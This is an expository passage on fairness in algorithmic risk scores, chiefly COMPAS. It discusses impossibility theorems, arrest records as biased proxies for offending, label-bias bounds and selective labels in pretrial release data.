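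In this example, the flags are equally reliable in both groups and the score catches the same share of people in each, but the false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first group. As long as the base rates differ, a developer can remove that gap only by giving up one of the other two equalities, unless the score's flags are never wrong.

In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The first term of the identity, which depends only on the re-arrest rates, contributes a factor of about 1.6. The last term contributes about 1.4, because COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of the Black defendants who were re-arrested and only 52 per cent of the white ones. Flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to be re-arrested than flagged white defendants, which reduces the ratio.

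Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested, instead of 28 per cent, to equalise the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

The gap ProPublica found can do harm even if the identity makes it inevitable. If a flag adds ten weeks to a defendant's time in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest spend an average of 4.5 extra weeks there, and white defendants 2.3. The other information in the file accounted for only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the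 charge.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for probability scores with no cut-off. It concerns three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it also do. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

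Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members with the outcome, and x the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, and therefore x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version of this result, so requiring the conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help much.

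### An error in the two-year sample

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening and found a mistake in the file that both sides had used. ProPublica had collected arrests only up to 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone screened after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. The sample therefore wrongly included 998 people, all counted as reoffenders.

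Without them, the two-year re-arrest rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent overall, from 51 to 43 per cent for Black defendants, and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants.

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the share of flagged defendants who were arrested again drops from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for white defendants, widening the gap from four percentage points to six. Northpointe's researchers had used the same file and also missed the problem.

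Barenstein found this error using the dates in the file and a histogram, which required no knowledge of policing in Broward County. Using arrests as the label is a different kind of problem, because a file that records only arrests contains nothing to compare them with.

### Reoffending as both sides measured it

Every quantity in the dispute comes from arrests. The base rate is a re-arrest rate, and a "false positive" is a person whom COMPAS flagged and police did not arrest again. That person may have committed no new crimes, or may have committed some without getting caught, but someone whom police arrested by mistake counts as a reoffender.

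The theorists knew that arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism in their courtroom example as future arrest. Chouldechova writes in her closing discussion that the outcome of interest is reoffence, "which is not what we observe". She cites FBI figures that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. She warns that findings about fairness may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another.

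Chouldechova's identity holds for any outcome, but the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent are arrest rates. If both groups in fact reoffended at the same rate, the exception for equal base rates would apply to reoffending, and the fairness measures would not have to conflict. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates how far the COMPAS error rates could change if some reoffending went unrecorded.

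Even a complete record of crimes would be an awkward label for pretrial detention decisions. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that American courts accept few reasons for holding someone before trial, chiefly the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a violent crime. A new arrest for shoplifting involves neither flight nor violence. The two-year window also extends past the end of many cases, when the defendant is no longer awaiting trial. They treat this as a failure of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept.

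### How arrests relate to offending

Whether re-arrest is an acceptable proxy for reoffending depends on the crime. The evidence of a racial gap in policing is strongest for drug offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it, according to work by Rothwell that Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite. People may well lie in surveys about drugs, but this could explain a gap of that size only if Black respondents hid their drug offences much more often than white respondents did.

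For such offences, re-arrest rates overstate Black reoffending relative to white reoffending. This matters for the general COMPAS score, which covers misdemeanours as well as felonies. In ProPublica's regression samples, 2,809 people had a new arrest of some kind and 652 had one for a violent crime.

Many researchers have therefore preferred to test risk scores on violent crime alone, where police have less discretion about whether to arrest someone. They could also point to national crime surveys, in which victims describe attackers whose racial mix roughly matches that of the people police arrest.

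In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on nearly 3.5 million criminal incidents that police forces in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender whom police had recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
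|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gaps for violent crime run in the opposite direction from the one for drugs. White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, slightly so for murder and rape and by a wide margin for robbery and assault. If these figures are accurate, re-arrest for violence understates Black reoffending relative to white reoffending.

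Much of this gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates in each area. But Memphis had 51 per cent of all the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5 per cent of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan. Some of the gap remained when the researchers compared offenders within the same police agency, where arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders.

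Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for why agencies that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests per crime. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, as they usually are when the offender is Black. Or residents who distrust the police, often after years of street stops and misconduct, may be less willing to help identify a suspect. Agencies may also record incidents differently. The FBI data can't separate these possibilities because they contain almost no information on why a reported crime did not end in an arrest. The lower arrest rate therefore shouldn't be read as leniency towards Black communities, and if the first explanation is right, it is a form of neglect.

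The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with a regression that controlled for the victim, the weapon, the place and the police agency. White offenders were still estimated to be more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault, though the difference for assault was close to zero. The estimate was also unstable. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers conclude that nobody should draw causal conclusions about race from such models, including those in earlier studies.

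These figures include only crimes that police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent incidents to them. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. Florida is not among the 16 states, so the study can't show how arrests relate to offending in Broward County.

The arrest rates above vary enough to distort a risk score. If two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40 per cent chance of committing one simple assault that police hear about, the first has about a 10 per cent chance of being arrested for it and the second about 22 per cent. A score that predicts arrest perfectly would rate the second person as about twice as dangerous. The same distortion can occur between offences. Because rape so rarely leads to an arrest, a score trained on arrests may underrate people likely to commit rape compared with people likely to commit aggravated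 assault.

The general COMPAS label counts drug arrests together with arrests for robbery and assault, and the racial errors in these two groups probably run in opposite directions. The net error for Broward County could therefore be in either direction. Working it out would take local evidence on which offences people committed and how police responded to each, and neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had any.

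### A file that became a benchmark

After ProPublica published its data, computer scientists adopted the file as a benchmark for comparing new methods of making algorithms fair. A typical paper reports that its method shrinks some gap in error rates on the COMPAS data while losing little accuracy. Bao and her co-authors, who include both criminal justice researchers and computer scientists, argue that this is a poor use of the file. Its labels do not reliably show who committed crimes, so a method that equalises error rates on them may leave the error rates for actual offending unequal, or make them worse.

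They blame the habit partly on how the field publishes. Conferences can give authors less than a week to answer reviewers, sometimes with a new experiment, so a free file with a column for race is tempting. Once a well-known paper has used the file, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out. Some forget what the columns mean. One co-author had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome for a defendant, because "high risk" is the positive label in the file.

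Bao and colleagues advise researchers who only need an example to use a well-designed simulation, and those who want to say something about courts to work with people who know how the records were made. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but still reports COMPAS results as a technical comparison with earlier work. It warns that the file has no reliable ground truth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, credits the file with drawing attention to the subject but sees several limitations in its continued use as an all-purpose benchmark. Critics surveyed in Weinberg's *Rethinking Fairness* (2022) go further and doubt that courts should be judged by measures of this kind.

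The practice has continued despite this advice. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists COMPAS among the three most common data sets in fairness research. It also gives a reason to distrust many results from the data, because each group's error rates varied radically from one model to another. A researcher who tests only a few models may therefore report a disparity, or a cure for one, that is due to chance. Combining the predictions of many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. If the base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that near-equal false positive rates must be accompanied by a gap in one of the identity's other measures.

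*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025) again used the Broward County file as its case study. Its method separates direct, indirect and spurious effects in the link between a trait such as race and an outcome. This goes deeper than comparing error rates, but the criminal histories in the file were still produced by the justice system, and the defendants' scores date from 2013 and 2014.

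### What courts do with the scores

The 2025 paper describes COMPAS as a tool used in the judicial process. It is one of many such tools, and Bao and her co-authors found in 2021 that jurisdictions used them in very different ways. Kentucky released some low-risk defendants automatically, while most places left the final decision to a judge. Cook County, Illinois, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2015 and recommended detention for people with the highest scores, although the tool's guidelines say not to use it that way.

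The meaning of "high-risk" also varies between tools. One study found that the predicted chance of re-arrest for a defendant with that label ranged from 10 per cent under one tool to 42 per cent under another. Judges often overrule the scores, and some studies suggest that they do so more for Black defendants than for white ones, though it isn't yet clear whether this widens or narrows the racial gap in who stays in jail. ProPublica's table can't be used to tell, because it compares scores with later arrests and leaves out the judges' decisions.

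## Why recorded outcomes cannot reveal their own bias

A larger file or a better statistical method could not have made up for the missing evidence about offending and policing in Broward County, because an arrest file shows only the combined result of how often people offend and how often police arrest them for it.

### Two worlds with the same records

An offence appears in the file only if someone commits it and the police detect it. Let u be the share of a group who offend, and d the share of those offenders whom police arrest. If police never arrest an innocent person, the share of the group with a recorded offence is r = u × d, and r is the only one of these three quantities that the file gives.

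Suppose r is 20 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. At least two very different situations would produce these records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offence, in either world | 20% | 30% |
| First world: people who offend | 40% | 60% |
| First world: offenders whom police detect | 50% | 50% |
| Second world: people who offend | 50% | 50% |
| Second world: offenders whom police detect | 40% | 60% |

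In the first world, group B offends more and the police catch the same share of offenders in both groups. In the second, the groups offend equally and the police catch a larger share of group B's offenders. But group A's true rate could be anything from 20 per cent, if the police catch every offender, to 100 per cent, if they catch one in five. Group B's could be anything from 30 to 100 per cent. On these records alone, group B might offend five times as often as group A, or less than a third as often.

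The same arithmetic applies in medicine. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study what they call disparate censorship. A diagnosis depends on a laboratory test, doctors test some groups less than others, and the data set counts everyone untested as healthy. The recorded rate of illness is then the true rate multiplied by the rate of testing.

### What a score learns in each world

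Suppose each group has 300 people, and a model sorts them by their features into those with a 40 per cent chance of a recorded offence and those with a 10 per cent chance.

| | A, score 40% | A, score 10% | B, score 40% | B, score 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded offenders | 40 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Offenders in the first world | 80 | 40 | 160 | 20 |
| Offenders in the second world | 100 | 50 | 133 | 17 |

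On the records, the score is perfectly calibrated across the groups. In the first world, it is also fair as a guide to offending, in the sense that it understates everyone's risk by half and 80 per cent of the high scorers in each group offend. In the second world, all the high scorers in group A offend, but only two thirds of those in group B do. A judge who detained every high scorer there would lock up 67 people from group B who would not have offended, and no such people from group A.

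With ten million people in the file instead of 600, the recorded rates would be more precise, but they would still be 20 and 30 per cent. Additional features would divide the table into narrower columns, each with its own offending and detection rates, but the file would still record only the product of the two. A better model would estimate that product more accurately. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky observe in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that most proposals for reducing algorithmic bias either impose a fairness constraint or collect more training samples. Neither approach would show which of the two worlds produced the records.

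Adding a feature can make a model's predictions worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) discusses an example by Michael Zanger-Tishler and colleagues in which a model uses past arrests to predict crime. Adding the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood improves the prediction of future arrests, so the new model would do better in a test against recorded arrests. But if policing has little to do with how people behave, the new model predicts crime less well, because it has learned where policing is heavier.

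Some measures do survive. If the model flags the high scorers, it misses 20 of group A's 60 recorded offenders and 10 of group B's 90, which gives false negative rates of 33 and 11 per cent. Both rates are the same for actual offenders in either world. The false positive rates are not:

| False positive rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the records | 25% | 57% |
| Against offending, first world | 11% | 33% |
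| Against offending, second world | 0% | 44% |

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) consider a firm whose past decision-makers wrongly marked some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified, always with the same probability. They prove that if the firm trains a rule on those labels to accept the same share of each group, or the same share of each group's qualified members, the rule still meets that criterion when judged by the true labels. A rule trained on them to equalise false positive rates does not equalise those rates when judged by the true labels.

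The result depends on the assumption that detection happens "always with the same probability", which in the example means that police detect high-scoring and low-scoring offenders in a group equally often. If they watch people with a criminal record more closely, as seems likely, the false negative rates are wrong too. We would need evidence about policing from outside the file to know whether they do.

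### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had this problem with things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to algorithms. They call what someone wants to measure a *construct*, and the assumptions that link it to observable data a *measurement model*. They argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the way it is measured.

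One example is height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging more profiles would make the estimated difference between the sexes more precise, but it would still be too large. Measuring people directly would avoid this error.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several kinds of evidence, and some of the related checks require only the numbers. One is reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured hasn't changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness, which is reason to doubt the model even without observing his teaching.

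Arrest data could be consistent from year to year whether or not they are biased, since a police force may catch 40 per cent of offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other every year. The scores would also look plausible, and so meet the requirement of *face validity*. *Content validity* requires a measure to cover the whole construct and nothing else. Arrests don't meet this requirement, but that doesn't show which group their omissions favour.

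*Convergent validity* means agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that it can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests, because they would all have the same gap. *Predictive validity* means that the measure relates as it should to things used in neither the model nor its label. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing predicted costs with blood tests, which worked because the blood tests came from outside the billing system. For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is always a matter of degree, and establishing it takes reasoning as well as calculation.

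### Causal accounts of a proxy label

A causal diagram, in which dots represent quantities and arrows run from cause to effect, makes the same point more formally. Kilbertus, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, used such diagrams to explain when fairness criteria computed from observed data fail, and to shift attention from choosing the right criterion to deciding what to assume about how the data arose.

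Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw a diagram for algorithms that support human decisions, with the target and the label as separate dots. They identify five ways in which the two can come apart:

- The label measures the target with error, as arrests do for offending.
- Past decisions changed the outcome. A care programme, for example, can improve a patient's health while raising the patient's costs.
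- The outcome is on file only for people who received a certain decision.
- Past decision-makers favoured some kinds of people when they chose whom to help, release or investigate.
- Something that nobody recorded influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Guerdan and colleagues divide building an algorithm into two steps. A developer first adopts a measurement model, which specifies how the label relates to the target, and then trains a prediction model on the label. The developer can test the prediction model on cases held back from training, but cannot test the measurement model this way because those cases also lack the target. Developers who skip the first step still adopt a measurement model, because they assume that the label and the target are the same.

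In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare, one imagines a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and considers what would still be worrying. If the label is arrest, perfect accuracy would not help show whether differences in arrest rates reflect differences in offending or in policing.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses a diagram to define a biased label. When the target causes the label, as offending causes arrests, the label is unbiased if people with the same true outcome are equally likely to receive a given label whatever their group. In symbols, with Y for the target, L for the label and A for the group, Pr(L | Y, A) = Pr(L | Y). The first world meets this condition because police arrest half the offenders in each group, but the second world does not. Checking the condition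 requires knowing Y.

Mhasawade and colleagues show that correcting a score can make a disparity worse when the label is biased. Using the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, they trained a model to predict medical spending without using race. At the score where the hospital began to consider patients for its care programme, white patients had higher spending than Black patients. Someone who trusted spending as a label would see a calibration error and might add race to the model to correct it. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race, spending at that score became equal. But Black patients, who already had more chronic conditions than white patients at that score, were now sicker by an even wider margin, because the model predicted more accurately how much less the health system spends on them.

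The researchers could see the damage because they had a second label, the count of chronic conditions, which they assumed to be unbiased. Their method needs at least one such label, and they leave open whether anyone can identify a biased label without one.

### Bounds

Even if researchers can't find out how many offenders went undetected, they can calculate what would follow from a given number. Fogliato and colleagues do this for COMPAS in their 2020 paper on noisy labels. They call people who reoffended without a new arrest "hidden recidivists". To keep the formulas short, they assume that there are no false arrests and that arrests record all reoffending by Black defendants. α is then the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists, so in effect it measures how much more offending is hidden among white defendants than among Black ones.

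Hidden recidivists sit among the people with no new arrest, and some of them have flags. Moving them to where they belong changes every error rate. The extreme cases are those in which the algorithm flagged all of them or none. Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the shares of white defendants who are, respectively, flagged with a new arrest, flagged without one, unflagged with one and unflagged without one. If there are at least α people in each cell from which hidden recidivists might move, the true rates lie in these ranges:

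(FP − α)/(FP + TN − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP/(FP + TN − α)

FN/(FN + TP + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + α)/(FN + TP + α)

TP/(TP + FP) ≤ true share of flags that are right ≤ (TP + α)/(TP + FP)

In ProPublica's file, white defendants would have the same reoffending rate as Black defendants if α were 0.12. Putting that value and ProPublica's counts into the formulas gives the middle column below.

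| | White, as recorded | White, if 12% are hidden recidivists | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

With α at 0.12, reoffending is equal across groups, but COMPAS's false positive rates still differ by at least 16 percentage points and its false negative rates by at least 9. At that value, the unequal error rates are not just a by-product of unequal reoffending, contrary to one popular reading of the impossibility theorems.

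The actual gaps may well be larger than the recorded ones. The false positive gap is narrower than recorded only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden recidivists, which would make the actual rate for white defendants higher than the recorded one. The false negative gap is narrower only if COMPAS flagged more than 52 per cent of them, which would make the actual rate for white defendants lower. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap is as wide as ProPublica reported or wider, whatever the value of α. If the flagged share lies between 23 and 52 per cent, both gaps are wider.

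Northpointe's side of the dispute is more fragile. COMPAS easily passed a statistical test of calibration across the two groups (p = 0.49), but Fogliato and colleagues calculate that 20 hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score can be hidden, it takes 30. Hidden reoffending can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. A score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overrate the risk of white offenders, but it could have been calibrated if 6.9 per cent of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

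These results rely on outside knowledge for both the size of α and the direction of the error. The direction is not obvious, because the researchers chose it with drug arrests in mind, and the later study of police records in 16 states found that arrests miss a larger share of robberies and assaults when the offender is Black. For a score that covers only violence, the hidden recidivists might have to be counted among Black defendants instead. The method allows for this, but the conclusions about COMPAS would change.

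### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds like these belong to *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this analysis. The user draws a causal diagram of how the records arose and sets a limit on how flawed they can be, for example that at most 5 per cent of labels are wrong. A program then searches all the causal models that fit the diagram and the data, and returns the smallest and largest values the fairness measure could take.

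The researchers first reproduced the COMPAS bounds. When they then assumed that all the errors were false arrests rather than missed offences, the bounds changed. The bounds changed again when the researchers assumed that errors depended only on a person's group and true outcome. Under this last assumption, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value, which is why that rate stayed the same in the two worlds above.

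Fawkes and colleagues then examined 14 data sets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. They judged that 69 per cent use a questionable proxy as the label, and that every data set has this problem, leaves out part of the population, or records outcomes that the organisation's own policies influence. They trained three kinds of model on each data set to satisfy various fairness criteria and calculated how badly each criterion could fail. The most robust measure compares the share of each group that the model selects and doesn't use outcomes. Measures based on how often flags are right were the most fragile. When they allowed for 5 per cent wrong labels and 5 per cent missing people in one data set about income, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure can express, so the original finding of fairness meant almost nothing.

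These are worst cases, and the truth is probably milder. Adding assumptions can narrow the range, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions make the analysis "dangerously misleading". They advise starting with as few as possible, to make clear which assumptions produce the answer.

Simulations can show roughly how much a given error matters. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and compared this with removing members of the group from the training data. Wrong labels made the models considerably less fair than missing members did, and even a weak label bias had a sizeable effect. A developer who recruits more people from a neglected group but labels them in the old way may therefore be working on the smaller problem. The experimenters knew which labels were wrong because they had changed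 them, but people working with real records don't have that information.

### A second measurement with a different history

The most satisfying solution is to measure the target again without relying on the same institution. Mikhaeil and colleagues show this for diabetes. They wanted to predict who has the disease, using a label that records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed it. An American health survey asks people about diagnoses and also measures their blood sugar, so it picks up undiagnosed cases too.

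Doctors have missed an estimated 29 per cent of diabetics without health insurance and 16 per cent of those with it. The missing factor in r = u × d, the share of cases diagnosed (d), is therefore about 71 per cent for uninsured people and 84 per cent for insured people. If 7.1 per cent of an uninsured group and 8.4 per cent of an insured group had been diagnosed with diabetes, the true rate would be 10 per cent in both.

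Their model refines this division. It assigns each person an unobserved disease severity and assumes that a doctor diagnoses the disease once severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. Diagnoses alone cannot determine the thresholds, so the researchers took them from published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes. When they checked the predictions against measured blood sugar, the model was well calibrated for both groups. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. Adding insurance status as an input made this worse, because uninsured people get fewer diagnoses and the models therefore rated them as healthier.

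The researchers offer this as a demonstration, not a full case study. They add that correcting for race or sex could conflict with American law against treating people differently on those grounds, even where the correction makes the predictions more accurate.

The second measurement can contain errors, as long as they are independent of the first one's. Guerdan and colleagues list several statistical methods that rely on this independence. Suppose a confidential survey of 1,000 people in group A identifies 300 offenders, and the police have arrested 200 people from the same 1,000. If 120 people appear on both lists, the police caught 40 per cent of the offenders the survey found. If they also caught 40 per cent of the rest, there are 500 offenders and this is the second world. If 150 people appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would imply that the police caught half of the offenders,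 so there would be 400 and this would be the first world.

The assumption "if they also caught 40 per cent of the rest" may not hold, because people who avoid the police may avoid researchers too. The overlap between the two lists would then be too large and the estimate of offending too low, and the lists cannot show whether this has happened.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, takes a more modest approach. Instead of trying to show that a model predicts the right thing, she tests whether it predicts a particular wrong thing just as well. The user names one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades for a law school admissions model, and an impermissible one, such as race. The test then has four steps:

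1. Using data set aside for the purpose, convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately.
2. For each person, calculate how far off each probability was.
3. Rank the outcomes for that person from best predicted to worst.
4. Check whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse on average than chance would explain.

The model passes only if it does. A failure is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

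Coston tried this test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7 per cent of people and the best predicted for 2.4 per cent, so the model passed for gender. It failed for race, which the data record only as white or non-white, because race was the best predicted for 91 per cent. A second model also failed, although it had been trained with a penalty for carrying information about race.

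Failing the test doesn't show that a model has learned race, because 93 per cent of the people in the data are white. Even a random score would fail. Step 1 would turn it into a 93 per cent chance of being white for everybody, which is nearly right for most people, and a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades, which is not close for anyone. Race would therefore appear to be better predicted than grades, even though the score contains no information about either.

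Other evidence in the paper does support the concern about the first model. A randomly chosen white applicant outscores a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89 per cent of the time, while a randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades outscores one with below-median grades only 63 per cent of the time. These comparisons don't depend on how many applicants are white.

Using the COMPAS data, Coston tested whether the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts that a defendant is under 25, or that a defendant is Black. The score failed both tests. The result for age may partly reflect how few defendants are under 25. The score narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

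Even if the model had passed, the question of the two worlds would still be open. The test compares the score with recorded arrests, which are the same in both worlds, so its result must also be the same. Coston acknowledges that a model could pass while predicting a poor proxy for crime. The outside knowledge in her test is the user's judgement about which outcomes are permissible, and for arrests that judgement is what is in dispute.

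### What is impossible and what is hard

Without information about detection, no analysis of features, groups and recorded outcomes can separate how often something happens from how often it is recorded. A recorded rate r is consistent with any detection rate d between r and 100 per cent, because an offending rate of r/d would produce the same recorded rate. Such an analysis also cannot show which group the records disadvantage, or whether a score that is calibrated on the records is also calibrated for the outcome it is meant to predict.

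How much this matters depends on how many cases the records could be missing. If they showed the outcome for 90 per cent of group A and 95 per cent of group B, and contained no false entries, the true rates could differ by at most ten percentage points. The problem is therefore fairly small for outcomes that are common and hard to miss, but it can be larger for crime and undiagnosed illness, which are less common and easier to miss.

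The outside knowledge needed can also be quite limited, since comparing two groups requires only the ratio of their detection rates. If police catch the same share of offenders in both, group B offends one and a half times as often as group A, whether that share is 35 or 90 per cent. For calibration, detection rates have to be equal between the groups among people with the same score. A court could therefore check its score for this kind of bias without knowing how much crime there is.

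Finding out what the records miss is possible but hard, and the difficulty varies a great deal. For diabetes, researchers can test the blood of a random sample of people. For crime, they have victim surveys, confidential interviews and studies of how police respond to reports, all of which have gaps. Mikhaeil and colleagues consider the true crime rate "empirically inaccessible" and think that any prediction of crime from arrests will reflect what its makers already believed about crime. That may be too pessimistic for offences such as murder, which rarely go unnoticed, but it seems about right for drug offences.

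## Records that exist only for people who were checked

A blood test or a victim survey can help when an institution has recorded an outcome badly, but often it has recorded no outcome at all. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a tax office learns what is wrong with a return only if somebody audits it. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be recorded. Chang and Wiens list examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, policing and the moderation of social media.

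Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants whose files are identical, releases 60 and detains 40. Of the 60, 12 miss a court date, a rate of 20 per cent. If the judge had released everyone, the number missing a court date could have been anywhere from 12, if all 40 detainees had turned up, to 52, if none had. A developer can train an algorithm only on the 60, and an auditor can test it only on people who were released, so a mistake about the other 40 may never be found.

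*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions that would justify assuming the 40 detained defendants would have behaved like the 60 who were released. Among people with the same recorded features, release must be unrelated to how they would behave, and every kind of person must have some chance of release. If the judge acted on something that isn't in the file, such as a sister's promise to drive the defendant to court, the data may support only a range of answers.

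De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the judge saw. For example, if judges detain everybody with three missed court dates, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from. The researchers propose filling some of these gaps with experts' decisions where experts consistently agree, which works only as far as the experts are right.

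### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, faced this problem in data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Using failure to appear as the label avoids the main problem with using arrests, since a court knows who didn't turn up. But the label exists only for the 73.6 per cent of defendants who were free before trial, of whom 15.2 per cent missed a court date.

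Poverty, as well as judges' decisions, contributed to the gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then has to pay to be released. Some people therefore have no recorded outcome because they were too poor to pay, whatever the judge thought of their risk.

The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the people it placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed a court date. Poor judgement could explain these releases, but so could a reluctance to jail anyone.

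To find out, the researchers used an asymmetry in the records. If an algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, that person's behaviour is on file. If it would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows what would have happened. They therefore looked for a test that only ever required jailing more people, and found one in the differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, and within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The comparison has four steps:

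1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, 82.9 per cent of their cases.
2. Remove the ones with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Count the missed court dates among those who remain.
4. Compare this with the count for the stricter judges' own cases.

The second most lenient fifth of judges detained an extra 6.6 per cent of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. Detaining the same number in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent. The algorithm could have matched the judges' 9.9 per cent reduction by detaining an extra 2.8 per cent of defendants. All of its extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, compared with only a third of the judges'.

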